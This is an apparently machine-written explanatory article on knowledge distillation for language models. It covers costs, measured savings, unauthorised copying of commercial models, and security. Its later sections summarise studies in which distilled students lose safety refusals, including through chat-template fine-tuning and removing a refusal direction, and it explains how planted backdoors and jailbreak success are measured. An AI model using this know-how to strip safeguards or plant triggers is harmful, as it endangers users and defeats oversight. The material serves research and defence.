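# Security properties of knowledge distillation for language models

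## What is knowledge distillation, and what would make it secure?

Knowledge distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers mostly use it to get a smaller, cheaper model that performs nearly as well as a large one, though how much they save depends considerably on which costs they count. Distillation is now an ordinary step in building large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

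Along with its skill, a teacher's outputs may carry its habit of refusing dangerous requests, its mistakes, a hidden behaviour that somebody planted in it, or passages it memorised from its training data. Experiments are needed to find out whether any of these reaches the student, and there is no reason to expect the same result for each.

### Learning from probabilities

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Ordinary training raises the model's probability for the token that came next in a training text and treats every other token as equally wrong.

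A trained model's probabilities carry more information than a single correct answer, because they also show which wrong answers are more plausible. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, built their method on this difference. They pointed out that an image classifier will seldom mistake a BMW for a garbage truck, but is far more likely to do that than to mistake it for a carrot. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, gave an example from language. For the blank at the end of "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful", Google's early language model BERT gave high probability to "day" and "life", and lower probability to a long tail of sensible words such as "future" and "story". Training on only the correct answer discards this information, so Hinton and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's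 whole distribution, which they called soft targets. The broader idea of compressing a large model into a small one is older. *KDFP* (2026) traces it to Bucila and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large model to produce training data for a small one.

A confident teacher makes the tail so thin that it hardly affects training. The remedy is a number called the temperature, T, which divides every logit before the softmax:

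$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Suppose a teacher gives the words "day", "story" and "spoon" the logits 4, 2 and 0. The probabilities, rounded, come out like this:

| | day | story | spoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The student would learn only "day" from the correct label, but it also learns from the temperature 2 row that "story" is a reasonable second choice, nearly three times as probable as "spoon". The ranking is the same at temperature 1, but the probabilities of "story" and "spoon" are too small to have much influence.

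The usual loss, meaning the quantity that training drives down, adds the two sources of instruction together. With q for the teacher's probabilities, p for the student's and y for the correct token, it is

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\bigl[-\log p(y)\bigr] \;+\; \alpha\,T^2 \sum_i q_i^{(T)} \log \frac{q_i^{(T)}}{p_i^{(T)}}$$

The first term is the cross-entropy with the correct token, which trains the student to predict the training text. The sum in the second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which trains the student to match the teacher. It is zero when the two distributions agree and grows fastest where the student gives little probability to a token that is likely under the teacher. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms. Multiplying by T² compensates for softening, which shrinks the second term's training signal by about that factor. Hinton and colleagues also wrote the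 second term as a cross-entropy, but *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) explains that the two versions differ only by a constant that does not depend on the student.

Suppose a student gives "day" the right logit but swaps the other two. The first term is the same as it would be for a perfect copy of the teacher. The second term, the KL divergence at temperature 2, is 0.15, or 0.62 after the scaling, so training can correct the swap.

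In practice, the teacher's term in the loss matters more than the term for the correct labels. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a considerably lower weight on the correct labels. When Sanh and colleagues removed parts of their loss one at a time, the average score on a set of language-understanding tasks fell by 0.3 points without the correct-token term and by 3.0 without the teacher's probabilities. It fell by 3.7 points when the student began from random weights instead of a copy of every second layer of the teacher. Copying layers is another route from teacher to student, and it bypasses the training data. The best temperature has to be found by trial. Hinton and colleagues found that very small students did best between 2.5 and 4, while larger ones did about equally well at anything above 8.

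One experiment in the 2015 paper trained a student on data from which every image of the digit 3 had been removed. The student still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set, after a single bias term was raised by an amount tuned on the test results. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's probabilities for images of other digits. This matters for security because it shows that a student can learn things its training examples don't visibly contain, although the experiment used a small image classifier with full soft targets and so settles little about chatbots.

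### From probabilities to written answers

Training a student on text generated by its teacher came from machine translation. In *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, Kim and Rush (2016) had a teacher translate the whole training set, kept its highest-scoring translation of each sentence, and trained the student on those translations as if people had written them. In their German–English data, the translation they kept held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's total probability. Students trained this way still beat students trained on word-by-word probabilities in English to German, and roughly tied with them in Thai to English.

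The method suits large language models because it needs only text. Early chat models such as Alpaca and Vicuna were trained this way. Later students were also trained on reasoning traces, the step-by-step text that reasoning models write before their final answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, introduced a large reasoning model and several smaller models distilled from it. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports that the training set had 800,000 prompts and that, on a 2024 mathematics competition, a student with 7 billion parameters scored 55.5% and one with 14 billion scored 69.7%. A trace reveals much more about the teacher per question than an answer does, which is one reason commercial developers usually hide full traces from users.

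### What each form needs from the teacher

A developer's options for distillation depend on how much access it has to the teacher. Response-based distillation trains the student on text written by the teacher, with or without reasoning traces. It needs only the access that a chat interface provides, which the literature calls black-box access. *KDFP* notes that this is the only option when the teacher is proprietary.

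Logit distillation uses the formula above. It needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token at every position, and the student normally needs the same vocabulary as the teacher so that the two lists of probabilities line up. In effect, the developer must have the teacher's weights or its owner's help. Older work uses the terms differently. *Knowledge Distillation* (Gou, Yu and colleagues, 2020) applies "response-based" to matching the output layer's logits, so the same label can mean two different levels of access.

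Feature distillation trains a student to reproduce the teacher's intermediate representations as well as its outputs. In *FitNets*, Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014) did this with extra parameters that translate between layers of different widths. Feature distillation requires deeper access to the teacher than any other kind of distillation. *LLM-Oriented Token-Adaptive Knowledge Distillation* (2025) points out that it is also inconvenient for language models, because someone has to choose which student layer should match which teacher layer, and the right choice depends on the architecture.

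On-policy distillation trains the student on text it writes itself. In the forms described so far, the student usually trains on text from the teacher or from a fixed dataset. Once deployed, though, it has to continue from its own text, and an early mistake can lead it further and further from anything it trained on. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) therefore had the student write the text and the teacher supply its probabilities at each step. Thinking Machines Lab compares ordinary distillation to watching a grandmaster play, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each of your own moves. The method requires a teacher that will score text it did not write, though the simplest version needs only the teacher's probability for each token the student chose.

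An owner who withholds the teacher's probabilities prevents logit distillation, but not on-policy training. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a student on-policy using only text from OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat. They trained a discriminator model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewarded the student for answers that the discriminator scored highly.

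### Three situations

Who owns the teacher, and who is doing the distilling, decides what there is to fear.

A developer that distils its own model into a smaller one can use any form of distillation and trusts the teacher as far as it trusts its own work. Nobody is trying to sabotage the student, so the risks are accidental. Safety alignment, the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, may not carry over to the student. The student may also be easier to fool than its teacher, and private passages that the teacher memorised may pass to it.

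A developer who does not control the teacher cannot check how it came to behave as it does. The teacher may be a commercial model behind an interface, a set of downloaded weights, or just a file of answers that someone else collected. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, started by training its student on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts-3, a collection of answers written by another company's reasoning model, though nothing about that dataset is suspicious. Having the weights does not help much, because the developer can compute every probability from them but cannot see how the model was trained. Someone may have planted a backdoor, a behaviour that stays dormant until a particular input, the trigger, appears.

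When a rival copies a model through its public interface, the risk falls on the teacher's owner. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, calls this adversarial distillation. A more neutral name is unauthorised distillation, meaning training on a model's outputs against its owner's terms. The rival typically sees only the outputs. The brief also warns that copies may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards, but it offers no experiment to support this, and the Forum's members have an obvious interest in the claim. The technique used does not show whether distillation is adversarial, since the brief's list of adversarial methods includes training a discriminator to tell teacher from student, a procedure Chi and colleagues published as ordinary research.

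### Three properties and how to measure them

"Secure" covers at least three properties, and a model can have one without the others. Integrity means that the student does what its developer intended and carries no behaviour planted by someone else. Robustness means that it keeps behaving as intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers the model was trained to refuse. Resistance to extraction is how hard it is to copy a model's abilities, or recover its training data, by querying it. Integrity is the main worry when the teacher is untrusted, and robustness is the main worry when a developer shrinks its own model. When a rival trains a student to copy someone else's model, the relevant property is the teacher's resistance to extraction, which the rival wants to be low.

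For the first two, the standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the behaviour the attacker wants. For jailbreaks, this is the share of harmful prompts the model complies with, and for backdoors, the share of inputs containing the trigger that set off the planted behaviour. A model that misbehaves on every input would also score 100% on the backdoor measure, so testers also need the false trigger rate, the share of inputs without the trigger that produce the planted behaviour anyway. Suppose a tester runs 200 prompts with the trigger and 200 without. If the behaviour appears 180 times and 4 times, the rates are 90% and 2%, and the backdoor is both effective and well hidden. If it appears 180 times and 170 times, the model misbehaves with or without the trigger, and routine testing would catch it.

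An attack success rate is informative only when compared with rates measured on the same prompts by the same automated judge, which decides what counts as compliance. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) tested a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before any distillation. Its attack success rate was 0% on the AdvBench benchmark and 36% on SORRY-Bench, which uses different prompts and a different judge.

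Resistance to extraction needs separate measures for copied abilities and for training data. For abilities, a natural measure is the share of the gap between an ordinary model and the teacher that the student closes with a given number of queries. In a speech recognition experiment by Hinton and colleagues, an ordinary model classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, the teacher (a committee of ten models) classified 61.1%, and a single student model classified 60.8%, closing about 86% of the gap. For training data, the analogous measure is the share of known training passages that an attacker can get the model to reproduce.

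### Three comparisons

If a distilled student complies with 41% of harmful requests, the teacher may have caused this, the student may have complied as often before distillation, or any further training might have had the same effect. To separate these explanations, the distilled student must be compared with the teacher, with the student before distillation, and with a no-teacher control, which is a student trained on the same prompts without the teacher.

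Budathoki and colleagues distilled Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from the 7-billion-parameter version of the same model on about 11,400 harmless instructions, using the model's usual chat formatting. The student's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench rose from 36.3% to 41.0%, compared with 38.8% for the teacher. A control trained only on the dataset's reference answers reached 41.7%, which differs from the student's result by about three prompts out of 440. The training therefore caused the increase, and the teacher added nothing to it. Without the control, one would probably have concluded that the student had picked up the teacher's laxer behavior.

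In another case from the same study, learning from the teacher's probabilities did make the student more harmful. A small Llama model started at 12.2% on the HarmBench benchmark, where higher is worse. The control, trained on the prompts and reference answers without a teacher, rose to 22.5%, while the distilled student rose to 39.8%, so the teacher's probabilities added about 17 points. Without the control, both cases would have looked like harm from distillation.

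Many distillation studies omit the control, often because they were designed to answer a different question. Chi and colleagues report that their 14-billion-parameter student rose from 50.0 to 52.1 on an automated chat evaluation where its teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7. They compare this with plain fine-tuning on the same teacher's answers, which gave 50.6. This comparison is the right one for showing that their method is better, but it doesn't measure how much the student's gain depended on GPT-5-Chat, because every student they trained had the same teacher.

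A control can also be too weak. In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, the teacher made 67 errors, the student 74, and a small network trained without a teacher 146. But that small network was also trained without any of the standard safeguards against overfitting, so some of the gap may not be due to the teacher. For language models, it is also hard to choose whose answers the control should train on. Thinking Machines Lab found that when Qwen3-8B was learning new material, mixing in chat answers sampled from Qwen3-8B itself preserved its conversational ability better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. If the source matters that much, a control trained on human-written text differs from the distilled student in style as well as in having no teacher, so a second control trained on the student's own answers would be worth running.

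## How much does distillation save, and which savings have been measured?

Distillation can save money in two ways. A small model costs less to run than a large one, which saves money on every answer it writes. A small model that learns from a teacher may also cost less to train than an equally good model of the same size that learns without one, but the developer makes that saving only once. The saving on running costs comes from the model's size rather than from distillation itself, since a model with 8 billion parameters runs at the same speed however it learned. The teacher improves the quality of a model that size.

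### The cost of running the student

Sanh and colleagues reported in 2019 that DistilBERT, the classic example of a distilled language model, was 40% smaller than BERT and 60% faster, and kept 97% of BERT's language-understanding performance. It was faster because it had half as many layers, and distillation from BERT limited the loss of quality.

For large language models, the saving depends on the teacher's architecture. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Its 32-billion-parameter student uses all of its parameters for each token, so it does nearly as much computation as R1, and the 70-billion-parameter student does almost twice as much. But the 32-billion-parameter student needs only about a twentieth of R1's memory, so it can run on one or two graphics processors (GPUs), while R1 needs at least a whole server.

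This saving comes with a loss of quality. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the teacher scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% and 62.1%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 28.9% on AIME, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, but it scored 33.8% on GPQA, below GPT-4o's 49.9%.

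The length of the answers also matters, because a student trained on long reasoning traces learns to write long ones. In *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) tested whether shorter traces would suffice. Two large teachers each solved about 283,000 problems, and two other models shortened the traces to 9–21% of their original length. The researchers then trained four students, with 0.8 to 20 billion parameters, in a main grid of 48 runs.

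Shortened traces made training 2.0 to 7.6 times faster and the students' own reasoning 3 to 19 times shorter, but they lowered accuracy in every configuration. A 9-billion-parameter student fell from 86.6% to 83.4% with one rewriter and 81.7% with the other, and a 20-billion-parameter student with a different teacher fell from 84.4% to about 77%. Removing the reasoning altogether took the least compute but gave the worst accuracy, at best 78.1% for the 9-billion-parameter student. The speed-up covers only the students' training. It excludes the compute needed to rewrite the traces, which makes more sense to spend when several students will use them than for just one.

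### The cost of training the student

For reasoning skills, the main alternative to distillation is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training makes its successful attempts more likely. DeepSeek tried both on the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. The RL run took more than 10,000 steps of 512 attempts each, or over five million in total. The distilled model made two or three passes through 800,000 training samples. It scored 72.6% on AIME and 62.1% on GPQA, compared with 47.0% and 55.0% for the RL model.

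DeepSeek calls distillation economical and says that RL on small models needs enormous computing power, but it published no GPU hours for either the distillation or the RL run. The comparison therefore measures a gain in quality, not a saving. The student's training samples contain about 4.3 billion tokens, and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, training the student would take roughly 1,500 GPU hours, or $3,000 at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes elsewhere.

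The clearest measured saving is in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). Alibaba's Qwen team continued training one 8-billion-parameter checkpoint in two ways, using only mathematics and programming questions.

| | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 55.0% | 42.0% | not given |
| With RL | 67.6% | 52.9% | 17,920 |
| With on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 60.3% | 1,800 |

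Distillation got better results with a tenth of the GPU hours. But the starting checkpoint had already been trained on text written by a teacher, so the comparison doesn't include a model trained without one. The team also doesn't state how much compute was used to train the teacher.

In the same experiment, the teacher seems to have supplied some new solutions, while RL seems to have made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The starting checkpoint solved 90.0% of the AIME problems when given 64 tries at each. RL left that figure unchanged, and distillation raised it to 93.3%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports the same pattern for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1.

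Other comparisons are less favourable to distillation. According to *Scale or Reason* (2025), the distilled model's lead over RL averaged 13.1 points in DeepSeek's test but only 1.8 points in a similar one by the French developer Mistral. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that RL beat distillation on Qwen2.5-32B, the base model DeepSeek used. A version trained with a newer RL recipe averaged 93.6% on reasoning tests, compared with 91.4% for a model distilled from R1. A second RL model reached only 85.1%, so DeepSeek's result probably depended partly on the RL recipe it had at the time.

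RL can also be cheaper than distillation on narrow tasks. In a small recommendation experiment in *Rec-R1* (2025), generating training data with GPT-4o and fine-tuning on it cost $15.60. RL matched the result after 210 seconds of training, which cost $0.48.

### Who pays for the teacher?

Nearly all of these comparisons leave out the compute used to train the teacher. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (September 2026), a variant of on-policy distillation raised a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to above 41% on AIME 2024 within 150 training updates. RL had reached about 25% by then, and only 35% after 240 updates. But the 8-billion-parameter teacher had first gone through 105 RL updates. If compute per update is proportional to model size, those equal about 490 updates of the student. Training the teacher and then distilling just this one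 student would therefore have taken well over twice the compute of the whole RL run, although it would have produced a better model.

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, worked out this accounting for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. With N for parameters, D for training tokens, and S and T for student and teacher, their cost formula is approximately

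$$C \approx 6N_S D_S + 2N_T D_S + 6N_T D_T$$

The first term is training the student, the second is running the teacher over the student's training text to get the teacher's probabilities, and the third is training the teacher. Whether the last two belong in the sum depends on the developer's situation.

Suppose a student with 1 billion parameters trains on 100 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7 billion parameters and trained on 140 billion tokens. The last column of the table shows how many tokens the developer could have trained the same small model on, without a teacher, for the same money.

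| What the student pays for | Operations (10²¹) | Ordinary training for the same cost |
|---|---|---|
| Its own training only | 0.6 | 100 billion tokens |
| Also running the teacher | 2.0 | 333 billion tokens |
| Also training the teacher | 7.9 | 1,313 billion tokens |
| The same, but ten students share the teacher's costs | 1.3 | 221 billion tokens |

A distilled student learns more from each token, so the question is whether it learns enough more to make up for the difference. To find out, Busbridge and colleagues trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss, its average error in predicting text, to within about 1%:

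$$L_S = L_T + g \left( \frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}} \right)^{\gamma}$$

Here L_T is the teacher's loss, and the constants A, B, α, β and γ are fitted to the data. The bracketed term shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The factor g grows as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. At some point the growth in g outweighs the fall in L_T, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student, which researchers call the capacity gap.

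Busbridge and colleagues found that ordinary training always gives a better model than distillation if all the compute used to train the teacher is counted against a single student. If the teacher already exists or has other uses, distillation gives a better model up to a certain compute budget, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that budget, ordinary training does as well as distillation even when the teacher's compute is not counted. They point out that this is expected, since otherwise learning from a body of text indirectly, through a teacher, would work better than learning from it directly with the same compute.

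These results concern predicting web text. As Song and Zheng note, they come from pretraining on a fixed dataset, and the thresholds should not be applied to reasoning models trained on traces. The capacity gap does seem to carry over in some form, since *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a similar cap on how much a stronger teacher helps in on-policy training.

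DeepSeek's own figures show that the cost of a distilled model depends heavily on which expenses are counted. Training R1 took 147,000 GPU hours, which the company values at $294,000. That excludes the training of V3, the model R1 started from. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) quotes a line from DeepSeek's V3 report that puts this at 2.788 million GPU hours. At $2 an hour, V3 and R1 together cost about $5.9 million. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore cost about $5.9 million if V3 and R1 are counted as trained only to produce it, or about $1 million if the total is shared among the six students DeepSeek released. But DeepSeek wanted V3 and R1 anyway. If their training is excluded for that reason, the 32-billion student cost around $5,000, which covers its own training and its share of the $10,000 spent on creating training data. None of these sums includes what Alibaba spent on the student's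 base model.

In the Qwen result, distillation saved 16,120 GPU hours on one student. If its teacher had needed as much extra training as R1, it would take ten such students to save as many GPU hours as that training used, or about 180 if pretraining is counted too.

A rival who copies a model through its public interface doesn't have to pay to train the teacher, because the owner already has. This is the situation where distillation looks best.

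### Savings that companies and governments assert

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese developers of copying Claude and says that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities "in a fraction of the time, and at a fraction of the cost" of independent development. The company supports its accusation with counts of exchanges and accounts, but it gives no figures for cost or development time and no comparison with a similar model built without Claude. The claim is plausible for the reason just given, but nobody outside these companies can tell how large the fraction is.

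In a joint advisory of September 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made a similar claim about Chinese developers that distil American models on a large scale. They wrote that such companies see "significantly shorter AI development timelines" and lower spending, but gave no figure for either.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost misleading. The figure is the rental price of one training run, calculated as V3's 2.788 million GPU hours at $2 each. DeepSeek stated in the V3 report that the figure excludes earlier research and experiments, but many readers took it as the cost of developing the model. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), for example, put it at a fiftieth of the cost of comparable models.

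The agencies object instead that the figure omits the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models, but they gave no estimate of that cost. Most of the American models they list came out after V3's release in December 2024, such as GPT-5, which came out in August 2025. Those models may have contributed to later versions of V3 and R1, but they could not have contributed to the run that cost $5.6 million.

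DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged that V3 may have learned from OpenAI's models indirectly, because the web pages in its training data included many answers written by those models. They denied deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining. Neither DeepSeek nor OpenAI has published a test of how much V3 gained from these answers.

Buying the distilled data would probably add little to the total. Anthropic attributes about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek. If each used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, they would have cost at most about $56,000 at $15 per million tokens, the 2025 list price for text from Anthropic's mid-range models. The "true cost" is large only if it includes a share of what the American companies spent on building the teachers, and the GPU hours don't determine whether to include that share.

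### How much does distillation explain?

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, doubts that distillation accounts for much of the Chinese developers' progress. In his newsletter Interconnects, he responded to Anthropic's accusations in February 2026 and judged DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges too few to noticeably affect its next model. But he estimated that the other two companies, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. By comparison, his institute's Olmo 3 used a fine-tuning dataset of about 20 billion tokens.

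Lambert's main argument is that a rival can copy a teacher's answers but cannot skip RL. The best models now depend on large amounts of RL, most of the compute for it goes into generating attempts, and the student has to generate these itself. In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, he concluded that distillation is becoming less important as RL grows. He still expects it to be very useful when a developer enters a new domain and needs a first set of worked examples.

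Lambert adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. The LessWrong post *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* gives some evidence for this. It describes Qwen models that did worse on benchmarks after training on answers from Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, both stronger models. But the answers were generic chat, and a rival would choose its prompts more carefully.

*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, makes the opposing case. It argues mainly that these capable firms, in a fiercely competitive market, would not run such elaborate campaigns if they did not benefit from them. It also cites Chinese engineers who describe their industry as reliant on such shortcuts, and adds that distillation saves Chinese developers scarce computing power. These are reasonable grounds for thinking that distillation helps, but they give little indication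 of how much, because even a modest improvement would justify the expense. At list price, even 400 billion tokens would cost about $6 million, and the US agencies report that the companies paid less by sharing subscriptions.

CNAS also overstates one comparison. It divides Lambert's estimate among the three companies and finds that each share exceeds R1's fine-tuning dataset "by orders of magnitude". CNAS puts that dataset at 6.4 billion tokens, so an equal share would be 8 to 21 times as large. The shares were also far from equal. By Lambert's method, DeepSeek collected 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning dataset.

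The two sides also disagree about particular models. The agencies state that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3, while Lambert thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have affected it. CNAS concedes that nobody has measured the gains directly. Measuring them would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, which is the no-teacher control at full scale. CNAS puts the cost of such runs at hundreds of millions of dollars.

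### Security in the efficiency studies

None of the studies above that measured a saving also measured security. The Qwen team compared its two 8-billion-parameter models on mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Griot and colleagues tested reasoning and knowledge. Busbridge and colleagues measured only how well their students predicted text. They warned that a student will inherit its teacher's biases, but did not test this.

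DeepSeek tested R1 for safety, including resistance to jailbreaks, and rated its safety as moderate, about the same as GPT-4o's. It reported only reasoning benchmarks for the six student models distilled from R1, although these are the models that people with limited hardware are most likely to run.

No one has published a figure for how a tenfold cut in training compute affects a model's refusals or its resistance to attack. Qwen's two models would be a good place to start measuring this. They have the same size and starting checkpoint, so a difference in their attack success rates would have to come from the last stage of training.

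## Does a distilled model keep refusing harmful requests?

In most published experiments, a model refuses fewer harmful requests after distillation than before it, and in a few cases far fewer. The student may not learn the teacher's refusals. This matters most when the student starts as a base model, which has only learned to predict text and rarely refuses. The student may also lose refusals it already had from safety alignment. Several of the students below comply with more harmful requests than either their teacher or their starting model.

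### Training on harmless requests

If the training data contain no refusals, the student has none to copy. In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) sent 48,000 medical questions to a teacher, the medical model Meditron-7B. For about $12, they fine-tuned a student, the 8-billion-parameter base version of Llama 3, on 25,000 of the answers. They gave 50 harmful medical prompts to the teacher, the student and the base model without fine-tuning. Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier, flagged 86% of the student's answers as unsafe, compared with 66% of the teacher's and 46% of the base model's. The gap was smaller on 5,000 machine-written prompts, with 65% flagged for the student, 49% for the teacher and 48% for the base model.

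A teacher that gives unsafe answers two-thirds of the time has few safeguards to pass on, so this is weak evidence about well-aligned teachers. It is also unclear how much the student learned from Meditron. Its answers were less similar to the teacher's than the starting model's were by one measure, and only slightly more similar by another. Jahan and Sun did not train a control on the same questions without the teacher, so any medical fine-tuning might have had this effect.

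Budathoki and colleagues ran such a control. Their students had already been through safety alignment, so a rise in the attack success rate means a student lost refusals. They used logit distillation on harmless instructions, and each student's teacher was a larger model from the same family. They presented the training text in two formats. The chat template wraps each message in special markers that show who is speaking, as a deployed chatbot does. The non-chat template uses only plain headings for the instruction and the response. All the attack success rates below come from tests in the chat format.

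| Student and benchmark | Before | Distilled, non-chat | Distilled, chat | No-teacher control, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0% | 19.2% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6% | 14.3% | 19.6% | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7% | 27.4% | 30.9% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2% | 29.8% | 39.8% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3% | 34.9% | 41.0% | 41.7% |
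| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7% | 17.8% | 30.8% | 31.9% |

Gemma's attack success rate on SORRY-Bench more than tripled with the chat template, but the control's rate was slightly higher still, so ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the rise. Training on the teacher's probabilities clearly increased the attack success rate only on HarmBench, by 6 points for Gemma and 17 for Llama. The increase for Llama depends on the choice of loss. When Budathoki and colleagues used the reverse KL divergence, which swaps teacher and student in the formula, the Llama student's attack success rate was 26.6%, only 4 points above the control.

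### What the chat template does

Budathoki and colleagues suggest that a model's refusals are tied to the chat markers it saw during safety alignment, and that training on thousands of harmless conversations with the same markers would weaken that association. This explanation is plausible, but their follow-up experiments only partly support it.

In one of these, they varied the teacher's template and the student's separately:

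| Who used the chat template | Gemma, SORRY-Bench | Llama, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 19.2% | 29.8% |
| Teacher only | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Student only | 18.3% | 13.4% |
| Both | 51.4% | 39.8% |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause. Their results barely support this, since using the chat template only for the student was at most 2 points worse than using it only for the teacher. The large losses appeared when both used it. This is puzzling because the Gemma control lost more than 40% of its refusals with the chat template and no teacher. Perhaps a teacher using the other format limited the student's losses, or perhaps the mismatch kept the student from learning much. They report no answer-quality scores for the mismatched students, which would help decide between these explanations.

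The same doubt applies to the main result. Gemma's score on a standard measure of overlap with reference answers rose from 22.4 to 30.2 when it trained with the chat template, but only to 23.6 without it. So the non-chat student may have kept its refusals because it barely changed in the format used for testing. Budathoki and colleagues reject this explanation because Llama's non-chat student improved less than the chat-trained control and yet did worse on HarmBench. But their argument depends on the 29.8% figure, and the same student scored about 12.5% with two other distillation losses. Their mixed training runs provide a better argument. When half the examples used the chat template, Gemma made 93% of the quality gain but only 65% of the rise on SORRY-Bench, so the two don't rise in proportion.

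They also measured how distillation changed each student's refusal direction, which is the average difference between a model's internal activations on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. After non-chat distillation, this direction was almost unchanged in all three students, with a cosine similarity to the original of 0.97 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. After chat distillation, the similarity was 0.53 for Gemma, 0.54 for Qwen and 0.75 for Llama. Gemma's internal separation between harmful and harmless prompts also fell by about half. However, the harmless prompts came from the dataset used for distillation, so the direction might have moved even if the students handled harmful prompts exactly as before.

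A small experiment that removed or added the direction gives more direct evidence that it matters. On 40 harmful prompts, removing it raised the attack success rate from 25% to 62.5% for the chat-distilled Gemma and from 20% to 55% for the chat-distilled Qwen. Adding the starting model's direction to the non-chat students lowered the rate in all three families, to 5% for Llama and zero for the others. Removing the direction from the chat-distilled Llama made 9 of its 40 answers repetitive or off topic, which is the only reason that model appeared safer.

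Budathoki and colleagues also changed the format at test time, which is probably the most important test for security. When tested without the chat template, the Gemma student trained without it complied with 41.0% of SORRY-Bench prompts, up from 19.9% before distillation. The Qwen student trained without the template complied with 57.7%, compared with 54.1% for the one trained with it. Training without the chat template therefore seems to shift part of the loss of refusals into a format that ordinary users never see. That helps a developer who controls the interface, but anyone who downloads the weights can choose the format.

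### Copying a safer teacher's refusals

If harmless data weaken refusals, one possible remedy is to train the student on refusals from a safer model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini as the teacher. They fine-tuned three students on its answers to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages, then tested them on 3,150 prompts from a different collection. They used GPT-4o to judge the answers, and by this measure o1-mini complied with 3.1% of the test prompts, a lower rate than any student's before training.

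| Student | Before | After training on all answers | After training on simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 5.9% |

All three students got worse in the main run. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, Gemma averaged 19.7% and Qwen 8.6%, both significantly above their starting rates. Llama's change was not significant, although it gave fewer safe answers and more irrelevant or garbled ones. Updating all of Gemma's weights instead of a small set of added ones made little difference (19.8%).

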